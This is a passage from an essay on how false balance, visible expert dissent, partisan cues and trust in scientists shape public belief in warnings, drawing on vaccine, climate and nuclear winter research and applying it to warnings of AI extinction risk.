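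Boykoff and Boykoff studied only articles, but research on the British scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine also covered readers. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children with an unusual bowel syndrome linked to autism. It contained no evidence that the vaccine caused either condition, but Wakefield told a press conference that giving the three vaccines separately would be safer. *Media coverage of the MMR controversy*, by Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, examined 561 stories from 2002, the height of the scare. Half of the television reports, but under a third of those in broadsheet newspapers, mentioned that most evidence pointed to the vaccine being safe. Many stories balanced a medical official against a worried parent, who was usually the more sympathetic figure.

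The same researchers surveyed the public in April and October 2002. *The media and public understanding of the MMR controversy* reports that the share who thought there was "equal evidence on both sides" rose from 39% to 53%. Over half of the stories had appeared by the end of February, so the impression spread after the coverage had peaked. People seem to have remembered that there were two sides but not how much evidence each had. The share who would choose the combined vaccine fell from 53% to 47%.

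These surveys had no control group, so other events could have contributed. The Vaccine Confidence Project reports that British uptake of the vaccine fell from 92% in 1995 to 80% in 2003. It cautions that this is not causal evidence, though it knows of no other reason for so large a fall.

Because Wakefield was the one raising the alarm, giving both sides equal coverage made a safe vaccine look risky, whereas in climate coverage it made a real danger look doubtful. In both cases, visible dissent pushes people toward thinking that nobody knows, which is more worrying for someone who felt safe than for someone who was already afraid.

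### One expert on each side

Experiments can isolate the effect of balanced coverage. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article with only one side's claims, or an article on an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for their lower certainty, as the gateway belief model predicts.

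In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether journalists can solve the problem by quoting both sides and reporting how many experts support each. He showed 402 Americans one of four statements that the Chicago economists had judged, along with the exact percentages who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some saw only the percentages. The rest also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments.

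| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Effect of adding two opposing comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is cheaper than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | Experts seem to agree much less |
| Higher taxi prices at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | Experts seem to agree much less |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | Little change |
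| A higher minimum wage costs low-skilled jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | Little change |

Koehler compared the two statements on which economists agreed with the two on which they did not, so the last column describes the average for each pair. When economists largely agreed, the comments also made participants less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

Koehler suggests several reasons why people who have the true figures still misjudge expert opinion. They may forget that someone deliberately chose the dissenting comment, and treat it as typical. They may take two speakers as a sign of two camps of similar size, and so shift their estimates toward half and half. Or seeing experts disagree may make them less sure of everything. He designed the experiments to test whether the effect exists, so they don't settle which explanation is right. He also chose topics few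 people feel strongly about, and people who have already taken a side may ignore the other side's expert.

Adding more experts to the stronger side may not help either. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments in which 887 people watched a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Criticism of the vaccine did about as much damage when five guests defended the vaccine and one opposed it as when the guests were split three to three. A short text before the program explaining how false balance misleads audiences did help. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers limit their conclusion to highly educated people.

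The result suggests that adding a hundred signatures to a warning about AI would do less than its organizers hope if one articulate skeptic gets equal time to reply. Explaining false balance to audiences beforehand would be misleading, however, because experts do disagree about the risk of extinction.

### How much dissent it takes

A small minority of dissenting scientists may be enough to reduce public support for policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans about an environmental problem. Telling people that 80% of scientists agreed, rather than 98%, significantly lowered their support for action. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. They concluded that people assume scientists agree unless told otherwise, and that a stronger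 consensus won't help much until skeptics are nearly silent.

That assumption fits poorly with the climate surveys, in which Americans guessed that only about two-thirds of climate scientists agreed. Perhaps people assume experts agree about a problem that is new to them, and stop assuming it after hearing experts argue for years. If so, an extinction warning may be most persuasive to people who have not yet heard a scientist dispute it.

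Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, measured how misleading dissent affects the whole chain of beliefs. They reanalyzed two experiments that used the Oregon petition, a widely debunked list of 31,487 American scientists who supposedly reject human-caused climate change. In the larger experiment, 392 people saw the petition and 363 solved a word puzzle instead.

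| Outcome | Puzzle group | Petition group |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree | 72% | 63% |
| Belief that climate change is happening (1–5) | 4.32 | 4.20 |
| Worry (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.38 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.24 |

All four differences were larger than chance would readily produce. The fall in support corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.12, slightly larger than the 0.09 gain from the 97% message in the American replication, so one petition can plausibly undo the effect of one consensus message. In the smaller experiment, 207 people first read the 97% message, and about half of them saw the petition a week later. The petition group's estimates of agreement fell to about 83%, against 90% for the others, but the difference in support was small enough to be chance. The earlier message may have protected them, or the sample may have been too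 small. Both samples leaned liberal, and Logemann and colleagues chose their analysis after the data existed, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

Neither the Oregon petition nor the AI open letters show what share of the field signed, though the letters' signers are real experts. An opponent could collect the names of two thousand engineers who think extinction is absurd, making a list as long as those of 2023 and 2026, and most readers could not tell which list better represented the field.

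### The nuclear winter dispute

Scientists have argued in public before about a catastrophe with no precedent. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could fill the air with enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. In *Science* in December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, and that about 100 megatons on major cities might be enough to cause months of frost. Sagan, whom millions knew from television, had already described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause such cooling.

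Critics reasonably objected that the model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds to spread the smoke unevenly or oceans to keep the land warm. Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that the calculations were too uncertain to guide policy. That December a committee of the National Research Council found that severe cooling was a clear possibility, with very large uncertainties. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results in *Foreign Affairs* from a three-dimensional model that included winds and the warmth of the oceans. The cooling was very roughly a third as large as in the 1983 paper, and "nuclear autumn" became a popular name for this milder effect.

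Thompson and Schneider warned that even a nuclear autumn could starve people in countries far from the fighting, through failed harvests and broken trade. But the critic Russell Seitz wrote in *The National Interest* that year that the theory had collapsed, and people remembered the idea that scientists had withdrawn the warning longer than they remembered the details.

Officials had never taken Sagan's advice. Congress ordered the Pentagon to study nuclear winter, and in March 1985 the Defense Department replied that the effect might well be real and that this possibility strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defense. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), describes how the subject then faded from the press and politics. But many years later Mikhail Gorbachev said that the scientists' models had spurred him to act.

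The dissent was not the only reason attention to nuclear winter faded. Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first met in November 1985, and as relations improved people had less reason to think about nuclear war. The lower estimates also did not settle how severe the cooling would be. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models and again found years of severe cooling, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would produce.

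Both the high and the low estimates described a disaster, but the public debate was about whether the theory was true. AI researchers could face the same problem. If a prominent scientist lowered an estimate of the chance of extinction from 20% to 5%, the risk would still be alarming, but news outlets would probably report that the scientist had backed down.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and LeCun publicly disagree about the danger of AI, with LeCun in the minority. In September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable. Bengio wrote that AI systems can already hack and persuade well enough to seriously harm people, and that the danger will grow as they get better at long-term planning. LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs,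 told Emily Forlini of *Fortune* that he had no such fears (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls the fears "extremely destructive" and says they are depressing some teenagers.

The three disagree mainly about whether people will have time to notice and correct mistakes as AI systems improve. According to the Korean site iNews24 (2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over. He thought that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Hinton fears systems smarter than people, which nobody has ever had to control. Both could be right about today's systems, but a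 viewer who sees a short clip of each man has little chance of learning that their disagreement is this specific.

Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, would probably learn only that the "godfathers" of AI disagree, and she may not know that they split two to one. Even if she did, she would be right not to make much of it, because three people are too few to represent thousands of researchers, and their fame makes them unusual. Some listeners will discount LeCun's view because he has an AI company, just as others discount warnings from executives.

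The problem is similar when an outlet asks only a handful of experts. For *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (2025), The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, asked Aaron Snoswell and four other experts, and three of the five said no. Suppose the editors had picked the five at random. Exactly two would say yes about one time in five if 20% of all experts held that view, and about one time in eight if 70% did. The result is compatible with a large majority on either side.

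A yes-or-no question also hides what the experts think. Two experts who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could be reported as disagreeing, because one says "no" since it probably won't happen and the other says "yes" since 5% is a high risk. Reporting each expert's probability and reason would take no more space.

### Is a divided field a reason for caution?

Stories that quote experts on both sides of the extinction question are arguably accurate, since experts do disagree about it. Koehler's results suggest that a pair of opposing comments does little harm when experts really are widely divided. This defense seems right for coverage of the danger itself, provided the story also indicates how many experts hold each view and how likely they think extinction is. It fails if the story uses that disagreement to imply that experts are equally divided over safety research or testing.

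People who fear extinction reply that disagreement about something so serious is alarming in itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, on their book's website. They point out that nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic, and they regard the split over AI as a sign of an immature field. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not build a bomb, so their disagreement was reassuring, but AI companies build more powerful systems every year without understanding how they work inside. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement does not prove their thesis.

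The inference that a field is immature because its experts disagree is shaky. Experts also disagree because they mean different things by AI, or because many of them are unfamiliar with the ideas behind the warnings, as Field found. Experts in established fields can disagree about forecasts too. Economists split on the minimum wage after decades of studying it. The scientists who argued about nuclear winter understood the physics of sunlight and smoke quite well, but they had no example to observe, and neither do AI researchers. The lack of an example is enough for the next step of the argument, which requires only that nobody can yet show which side is right.

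An outsider who gives both sides some weight could average their estimates of the risk. Hinton's is 10%. If LeCun's were one in ten thousand, a figure invented here for illustration, the simple average would be about 5%. With equal weights, even a nearly certain skeptic can only halve the estimate. The outsider would have to trust LeCun about a hundred times as much as Hinton to bring it down to 0.1%. Another standard method, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about one in 300. The simple average makes more sense if one man has the right picture of AI and the other has the wrong one, and the geometric mean if each has part of the evidence. Either result is far too high to ignore when the outcome is the death of eight billion people.

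But giving two people equal weight repeats the mistake that Koehler's participants made, unless each of them speaks for a large part of the field. On almost any subject, someone with credentials is alarmed. A British parent who gave Wakefield half the weight in 2002 could have concluded that the vaccine was probably too risky. The argument is stronger for AI because surveys find that a large share of researchers, rather than a single doctor, take the danger seriously.

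The last step, from a serious risk to caution, depends on the downsides of caution. The parent in 2002 felt cautious skipping the vaccine but left the child exposed to measles. Slowing AI down could also lead to deaths if it delayed medical discoveries, and a country that paused alone might let a rival take the lead. Safety research, independent testing and plans for an emergency halt have comparatively small downsides, and a one in 300 chance is enough to justify them. A ban on superintelligence would give up much more, so its supporters need to show that the risk is well above that figure or that the lost benefits are small.

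Yudkowsky and Soares go slightly too far when they write that a lack of consensus is "not evidence that things are fine." If every leading AI researcher agreed with Hinton, that would be good evidence of danger, so finding that some don't must be at least a little reassuring. LeCun's disagreement should lower a reasonable person's estimate of the danger, though not to zero.

### A prediction for AI

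Researchers could test how visible dissent affects an extinction warning by randomly assigning participants to three groups. One would read Hinton's warning, one would read the same warning followed by LeCun's reply, and one would read nothing about AI. The predictions below assume that about half of the participants start out holding each belief. They are based mainly on the petition experiment and on YouGov's 2023 test, in which adding the critics' reply barely changed support for a pause.

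| Comparison | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and reply against warning alone: average guess of how many AI researchers see a serious danger | 5 to 15 points lower | No fall |
| Same groups: share who believe AI could cause extinction | 2 to 6 points lower | No fall, or more than 10 points lower |
| Same groups: share who support mandatory safety tests | 0 to 4 points lower | A larger fall than in belief |
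| Warning and reply against no text: share who believe AI could cause extinction | Higher | Lower |

The third row is the least certain. In the petition experiment, support for action fell about as much as belief did, but people may want safety tests because the experts disagree.

The last row compares the MMR scare with Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment. If most people have given AI extinction little thought, seeing scientists argue about it on television should worry them more than hearing nothing about it, as the vaccine dispute seems to have done. If they already assume scientists see a danger, hearing the argument should make them less concerned, and campaigners would do better to avoid debates with skeptics.

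## Identity-protective cognition and party cues

Many Americans have already taken a side on climate change, usually their party's, which they had not done on the economic questions in Koehler's experiment. Social scientists disagree about how that happened. One explanation is identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's. Another is that people follow party cues, which are signals from party leaders about which position their supporters should hold.

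Suppose three neighbors dismiss the same government report on global warming. Ray is protecting his identity. He works at an oil refinery, where his coworkers would shun him for taking the report seriously, so he looks for flaws in it without quite noticing why. Lou is following a party cue. He hasn't opened the report, but the senator he votes for called it nonsense, and he would have believed it if she had praised it. Marta is reasoning sensibly from what she already believed about the source. She read every page, but the same agency once forecast a flood in her town that never came, so she gives its predictions little weight. All three would give a pollster the same answer, so the poll wouldn't show their different reasons.

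Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) describe a refinery worker like Ray in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, and argue that his behavior makes sense for him. His beliefs about the climate won't change it, but he could lose his friends by holding the wrong opinion. But if everyone reasons this way, the country will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all.

### Who counts as an expert

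In 2011, Dan Kahan, the critic of the gateway belief model, worked with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman on the experiment most relevant to scientists' warnings. They asked about 1,500 Americans to imagine that a friend planned to read a book on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handgun laws, and wanted to know whether its author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The invented author had a doctorate from one elite university, a job at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw an excerpt that described the risk as high or low.

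Kahan sorts people by their values more than by party. Hierarchical individualists respect rank and dislike interference with private business. Egalitarian communitarians want less inequality and more collective responsibility. When an author wrote that climate change was a serious risk, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When an author with the same credentials played down the risk, hierarchical individualists were more likely to accept him as an expert. The two groups split in the same way over authors who wrote about nuclear waste and guns.

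The two groups also disagreed about what most scientists thought. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that both sides respect scientific authority but notice and believe different scientists. If that is right, adding eminent signers to a warning about AI would do little to persuade skeptics once the subject had divided people, because skeptics would not trust those signers as experts.

But the experiment can't show that people were protecting an identity, because Marta and Ray would respond to it in the same way. Anyone would think less of a geographer who said the earth was flat, however good the credentials. Someone already confident that global warming is a minor problem has a similar reason to doubt a scientist who calls it serious.

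### How two sensible people can move apart

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in a 2019 review in *Nature Climate Change* that most of the evidence for identity-protective reasoning about climate change could be explained equally well by people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

The same warning can push people who start out agreeing far apart. For example, Ana and Ben both think there is a 40% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Then scientists at the company that built it publish a warning about it, while the company keeps selling it. Ana thinks companies discourage bad news, so scientists usually speak up only when something is wrong. Ben thinks a company that feared its product would withdraw it, and that frightening talk advertises the product's power.

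The table shows 100 hypothetical systems of this kind, 40 dangerous and 60 safe. Each of them uses Bayes' rule by counting the systems that would come with a warning and finding what share of those are dangerous.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that would come with a warning | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Safe systems that would come with a warning | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 32 of 56, or 57% | 12 of 48, or 25% |
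| Chance of danger if no warning comes | 8 of 44, or 18% | 28 of 52, or 54% |

They started at the same point, read the same text and ended up 32 percentage points apart. Neither was thinking about what friends or party leaders would say.

The gap can also widen when people agree about the source. Suppose Ana had started at 50% and Ben at 5%, and both thought scientists were twice as likely to issue a warning if their system was dangerous. Ana would rise to 67% and Ben to about 10%. Both would have moved toward the warning, but the gap would have grown from 45 points to 57, and a newspaper might report that the warning had polarized the public.

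The last row of the table suggests how to tell Ben from someone who is protecting an identity. Because a warning reassures Ben, the lack of one must worry him. If he is unworried either way, he isn't learning from the scientists. Researchers could check this by asking people, before showing them anything, what they would conclude from each possible result, but few experiments do.

Even then, the distinction is not entirely clear. Ben may have picked up his view of AI companies from his friends or a politician, then applied it logically.

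### Do better reasoners divide more?

Kahan's main argument against purely innocent explanations was that if ignorance caused the disagreement over climate change, people who know more and are better with evidence should disagree less. In the 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,540 Americans a science quiz and word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to use numbers, and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists averaged 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. Higher scores on the quiz and problems went with slightly more worry among egalitarian communitarians and slightly less among hierarchical individualists, so the gap was widest among the highest scorers.

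The correlations were weak, at 0.08 in one group and −0.12 in the other, so knowledge and numeracy accounted for roughly 1% of the differences among people who shared a worldview. The study also couldn't show why the gap widened. People who score well on a science quiz probably follow the news more closely, and so know better what their side thinks.

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some saw invented results from a skin cream trial, and others saw the same numbers presented as the effect of banning concealed handguns.

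| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one, so in this table the ban is associated with less crime. The ban can look like a failure at first because crime rose in far more of the cities that had one, but there are also more of those cities in the table. In other versions, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

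Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. With the skin cream, skill with numbers helped everyone equally, and 75% of those scoring in about the top tenth answered correctly. With the gun ban, skill helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. The researchers estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favored their side, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans. They inferred that people who are good with numbers make the extra effort only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

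This result became famous partly because it was so discouraging, but the estimate behind it was imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two groups had a margin of error of 16 points, and only about 110 people scored in the top tenth, split across four versions of the problem.

Later attempts to reproduce it mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and Ellen Peters argued that the samples in the early failed attempts were too small and too unlike the American public. A guest writer on the Cultural Cognition Project website questioned whether one of those attempts was a convincing replication.

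Stagnaro and his colleagues tried to address that objection. They consulted one of the original researchers about the sample, then tested 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel. The topics were gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. More numerate people read the table better whether or not they liked the answer, and on gun control the pattern was, if anything, the opposite of the original finding.

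Stagnaro and colleagues' results supported one part of Kahan's theory. Participants were about 9 points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, and the difference was still about 8 points after the researchers controlled for each person's prior beliefs about the policy. This is hard to explain as sensible updating, because participants only had to say what the numbers in a table showed. However, *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, a preregistered experiment with 1,000 adults, found that numeracy strengthened bias toward people's earlier attitudes but not toward their party. The two experiments leave some doubt about whether the bias comes from belonging to a group or from having an opinion.

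People seem to judge arguments much as they read tables. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* tested whether people could spot fallacies, and more careful reasoners did better even when the fallacy supported their own view. So there is little reason to fear that explaining the evidence about AI in more detail would harden educated people's opinions.

### Party leaders and the climate divide

Identity-protective cognition alone does not explain when Americans split over climate change. Limits on fossil fuels have always threatened people who dislike interference with business, so on that explanation alone the split should have come as soon as scientists proposed them. But in the late 1990s, Gallup found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. Ten years later, Democrats were more than 30 percentage points more likely to say so. In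 the meantime the science had become stronger, and the two groups' basic values had probably not changed much.

According to *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), political leaders' behavior often drives partisan splits in public opinion. Voters adopt their preferred party's position as a shortcut, sometimes with little regard for its accuracy.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) tested whether these signals came before or after changes in public opinion. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate skepticism for every quarter from 2001 to 2014 and every year from 1986 to 2014, and used software to count the messages from each party's leaders in news coverage. Skepticism among Republican voters rose after Democratic leaders spoke up for climate science more often. Changes in opinion did not predict later changes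 in the messages, so the politicians seem to have been leading opinion. Republican leaders' statements had no consistent relationship with skepticism.

Cues from the opposing party can turn people against a position. A Republican who has never thought about the climate may conclude that it is a Democratic cause after hearing prominent Democrats talk about it constantly. Democrats can react the same way. In its account of the study, Big Think mentions earlier research on the run-up to the Iraq War, when Democratic voters had only mixed messages from their own leaders and reacted against Republican support for the war.

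The order of events doesn't prove that the cues caused the skepticism. When Democrats propose a climate bill, they talk about the climate more, but the bill itself also gives people who dislike regulation a reason to become skeptical. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment in which about 3,000 adults read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The cues again made some respondents more skeptical. This supports their account, though one message in a survey is much weaker exposure than years of news.

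They also challenged the popular rival explanation that oil companies and conservative groups misled the public, arguing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that there is little evidence this campaign reached ordinary people directly. Their argument seems compatible with the leaked 1998 plan to plant doubt in the news, because the campaign could have influenced politicians and journalists, who then influenced voters.

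Research on the public's overall concern about the climate also finds that political leaders have a large influence. Carmichael and Brulle, in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 to compare the effects of extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, signals from political leaders, and campaigning for and against action. Leaders' signals, campaigning, weather and the state of the economy all affected concern. Media coverage did too, but it mostly reflected what leaders said and how the economy was doing. Publishing scientific information had no effect.

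The findings on weather show how unstable this kind of analysis can be. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, had applied a similar approach to polls from 2002 to 2010 and found no effect of extreme weather. The results on leaders and scientific information were much the same in both studies, so they are more reliable. They don't contradict the experiments on consensus messages, because participants in those experiments were all shown the message.

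Evolution is perhaps the most useful comparison for AI. Many American conservatives reject both human-caused climate change and evolution. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. Politicians talk about climate change but rarely about evolution, which conservatives are more likely to hear about in church. A group can therefore reject a scientific claim for decades without politicians leading it, if the claim conflicts with something its members care about and they discuss it among themselves.

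A statistical study by Magnus and a co-author also found that social pressure from friends and neighbors affected public opinion on climate much more than the media did. In their model, concern about the climate in Democratic counties would rise very slightly even if Republicans controlled all the news. That fits Ray better than Lou, though the friends and neighbors may have first learned their views from politicians.

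### How COVID-19 vaccination split by party

Vaccines are a cleaner test, because Americans had lived with them for generations before party became important to views of them. In 2019, 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. An earlier exception came in 2009, when Barack Obama's government promoted a swine flu vaccine and Republicans were noticeably less willing than Democrats to take it.

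The COVID-19 vaccines became a partisan issue before any were available. During the 2020 election campaign, President Trump promised one quickly, and leading Democrats said they would not take his word for its safety. Gallup found that the share of Democrats willing to be vaccinated fell by about 25 points between August and late September, to roughly half, before recovering later that autumn. After Joe Biden took office and began promoting the vaccines, Republicans were slower than Democrats to get vaccinated. The health research group KFF found that 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had received at least one dose by September 2021.

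Identity-protective cognition does not easily explain the Democrats' dip, because vaccination threatened their values no more in September 2020 than it had in August. Their views changed with the politics, as the party-cue account predicts. But Republicans did not simply follow Trump. His government had paid for much of the vaccines' development and he recommended them, yet some supporters booed him for doing so at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. By then, signals from the Biden administration, from conservative broadcasters and from governors who opposed vaccine mandates seem to have had more influence.

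Trump's endorsement still had some effect. In 2021 Sophia Pink and colleagues showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either a message in favor of vaccination from Republican or Democratic leaders, or a neutral text. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw the Democratic one, and about 6% higher than those who saw the neutral text. It is not clear how many participants went on to get a dose.

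Misreading data doesn't seem to explain the divide. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports that 1,114 Democrats and Republicans interpreted tables about masks, lockdowns, hydroxychloroquine and vaccines with about the same accuracy. However, according to PsyPost, researchers who surveyed 1,267 Americans five times between February and July 2020 found that perceptions of the disease's risk split along political lines, and more sharply among people with higher cognitive ability. Both results could hold if Republicans and Democrats read tables equally well but hear different claims about the pandemic from the people they listen to, and if people with higher cognitive ability hear more of those claims.

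After opinion on one vaccine split along party lines, the split spread to others. Although the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had not changed, Republican support for requiring it in schools had fallen to 57% by 2023, while Democratic support had barely moved.

### Two rival predictions for AI

Few scientific questions divide the public. Kahan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that Americans are not polarized over antibiotics or cell phone radiation, and that the conditions for identity-protective cognition are rare. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because its defenders can explain any issue without a divide by saying the conditions were missing. The table therefore uses a stronger, testable version, which predicts a divide whenever a warning threatens a group's values.

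| | If threatened values cause the divide | If party leaders cause it |
|---|---|---|
| When it appears | Once people connect the warnings with limits on business, even if leaders are silent or split | Only after leaders of the two parties take opposite sides |
| Who divides first | People with the strongest views on regulation and authority, whether or not they follow politics | Supporters who follow politics closely |
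| Who doubts the warnings | Hierarchical individualists | Supporters of whichever party's leaders reject them |
| Result that would contradict it | Years of publicity for a proposed ban, and no gap between people with different values | A wide gap before leaders disagree, or one that is just as wide among people who ignore politics |

It is harder to predict who will doubt scientists' warnings about AI than who will doubt their warnings about climate change. Strict limits on AI companies would probably put off people who dislike regulation. But egalitarians have reason to distrust both the companies' boasts and their warnings, because the companies are large, rich and largely unregulated. Religious conservatives may object to building machines that could replace people. Neither values nor party cues pointed clearly in one direction in 2025, when Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the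 *Statement on Superintelligence*.

Conservatives' doubts about climate change are not a good reason to assume that they will also be the ones who doubt warnings of AI extinction. *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, a study of ten European countries, cites a meta-analysis in which liberals and conservatives were equally biased about information that contradicted their attitudes. If Democratic leaders had dismissed the extinction warnings and Republican leaders had embraced them, the party-cue account would predict more doubt among Democrats.

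Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, doesn't follow the debate over AI. According to the party-cue account, she should be among the last to change her mind, perhaps months after a cue such as Donald Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026. A politically active neighbor who votes the same way should change views sooner.

Ordinary polls are too small to show whether the party gap is wider among people who follow politics closely. A survey of 1,000 people might include 300 supporters of each party, half of whom follow politics closely. The gap would have to be about 16 points wider among attentive people than among inattentive ones before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 respondents, a difference of about 5 points would be enough. Pollsters would therefore need to combine many surveys or run one as large as YouGov's first in April 2023.

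An experiment could separate the two accounts faster. Researchers would give everyone the same extinction warning but randomly vary the proposed remedy, either strict federal limits on AI companies or more money for American scientists to make AI safe. They would separately vary who endorsed the warning: nobody, Republican senators or Democratic senators. If threatened values matter most, people who dislike regulation should believe the warning less when it comes with federal limits, even without an endorsement. If party cues matter most, belief should depend heavily on the senators' party and little on the remedy. Detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the parties would take about 800 supporters of each party in each version being compared.

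## Trust in the people who warn

Ana and Ben read the same warning and changed their views in opposite directions because they disagreed about why a company's scientists speak up. Listeners judge both the competence of anyone who warns them (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and the speaker's motive (whether the speaker would say the same thing if it were false). The psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale separated the two in the early 1950s, calling them expertise and trustworthiness. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* uses a newer model that divides motive into benevolence (wishing the listener well) and integrity (being honest).

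With AI, judgments about a person's expertise and motives conflict. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman know what the latest models can do because their companies build them, but this also means they stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on what people think of AI. A volcanologist who warns of an eruption has no comparable financial interest in the volcano. As early as May 2023, Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) pointed out that many of the warnings came from "the people building these systems."

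### AI scientists compared with climate scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used surveys from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center to measure trust in three groups of scientists. Nationally representative panels of 1,500 to 1,800 American adults rated climate scientists in November 2023, and AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. They rated each group on 13 items from 1 to 5, with higher scores always more favorable.

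| Item | AI, 2025 | Climate, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

People rated AI scientists nearly as competent as climate scientists (a gap of 0.18) but much less trustworthy (a gap of 0.65). The climate ratings are older, but ratings of science in general hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so the difference in timing probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

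Walter and colleagues name the fear of unintended consequences as the main driver of the negative ratings, but doubts about motive seem to matter about as much. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, and their gap with climate scientists was widest there, at 0.66. The gap on trustworthiness was almost identical, and in the comparison with science in general it was the larger of the two.

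The unintended-consequences item is also a strange measure of distrust in extinction warnings. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI research may have terrible consequences nobody intends, so a respondent who believed them would rate AI scientists lower on this item. The survey question covered AI scientists as a group, so the results can't separate people who distrust the warnings from people who believe them.

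Political ideology made surprisingly little difference to how people rated AI scientists, and neither liberals nor conservatives had dismissed them as of 2025. The average ratings given by the two groups differed by 0.28 points for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in views of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists.

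### Distrusted but often thought sincere

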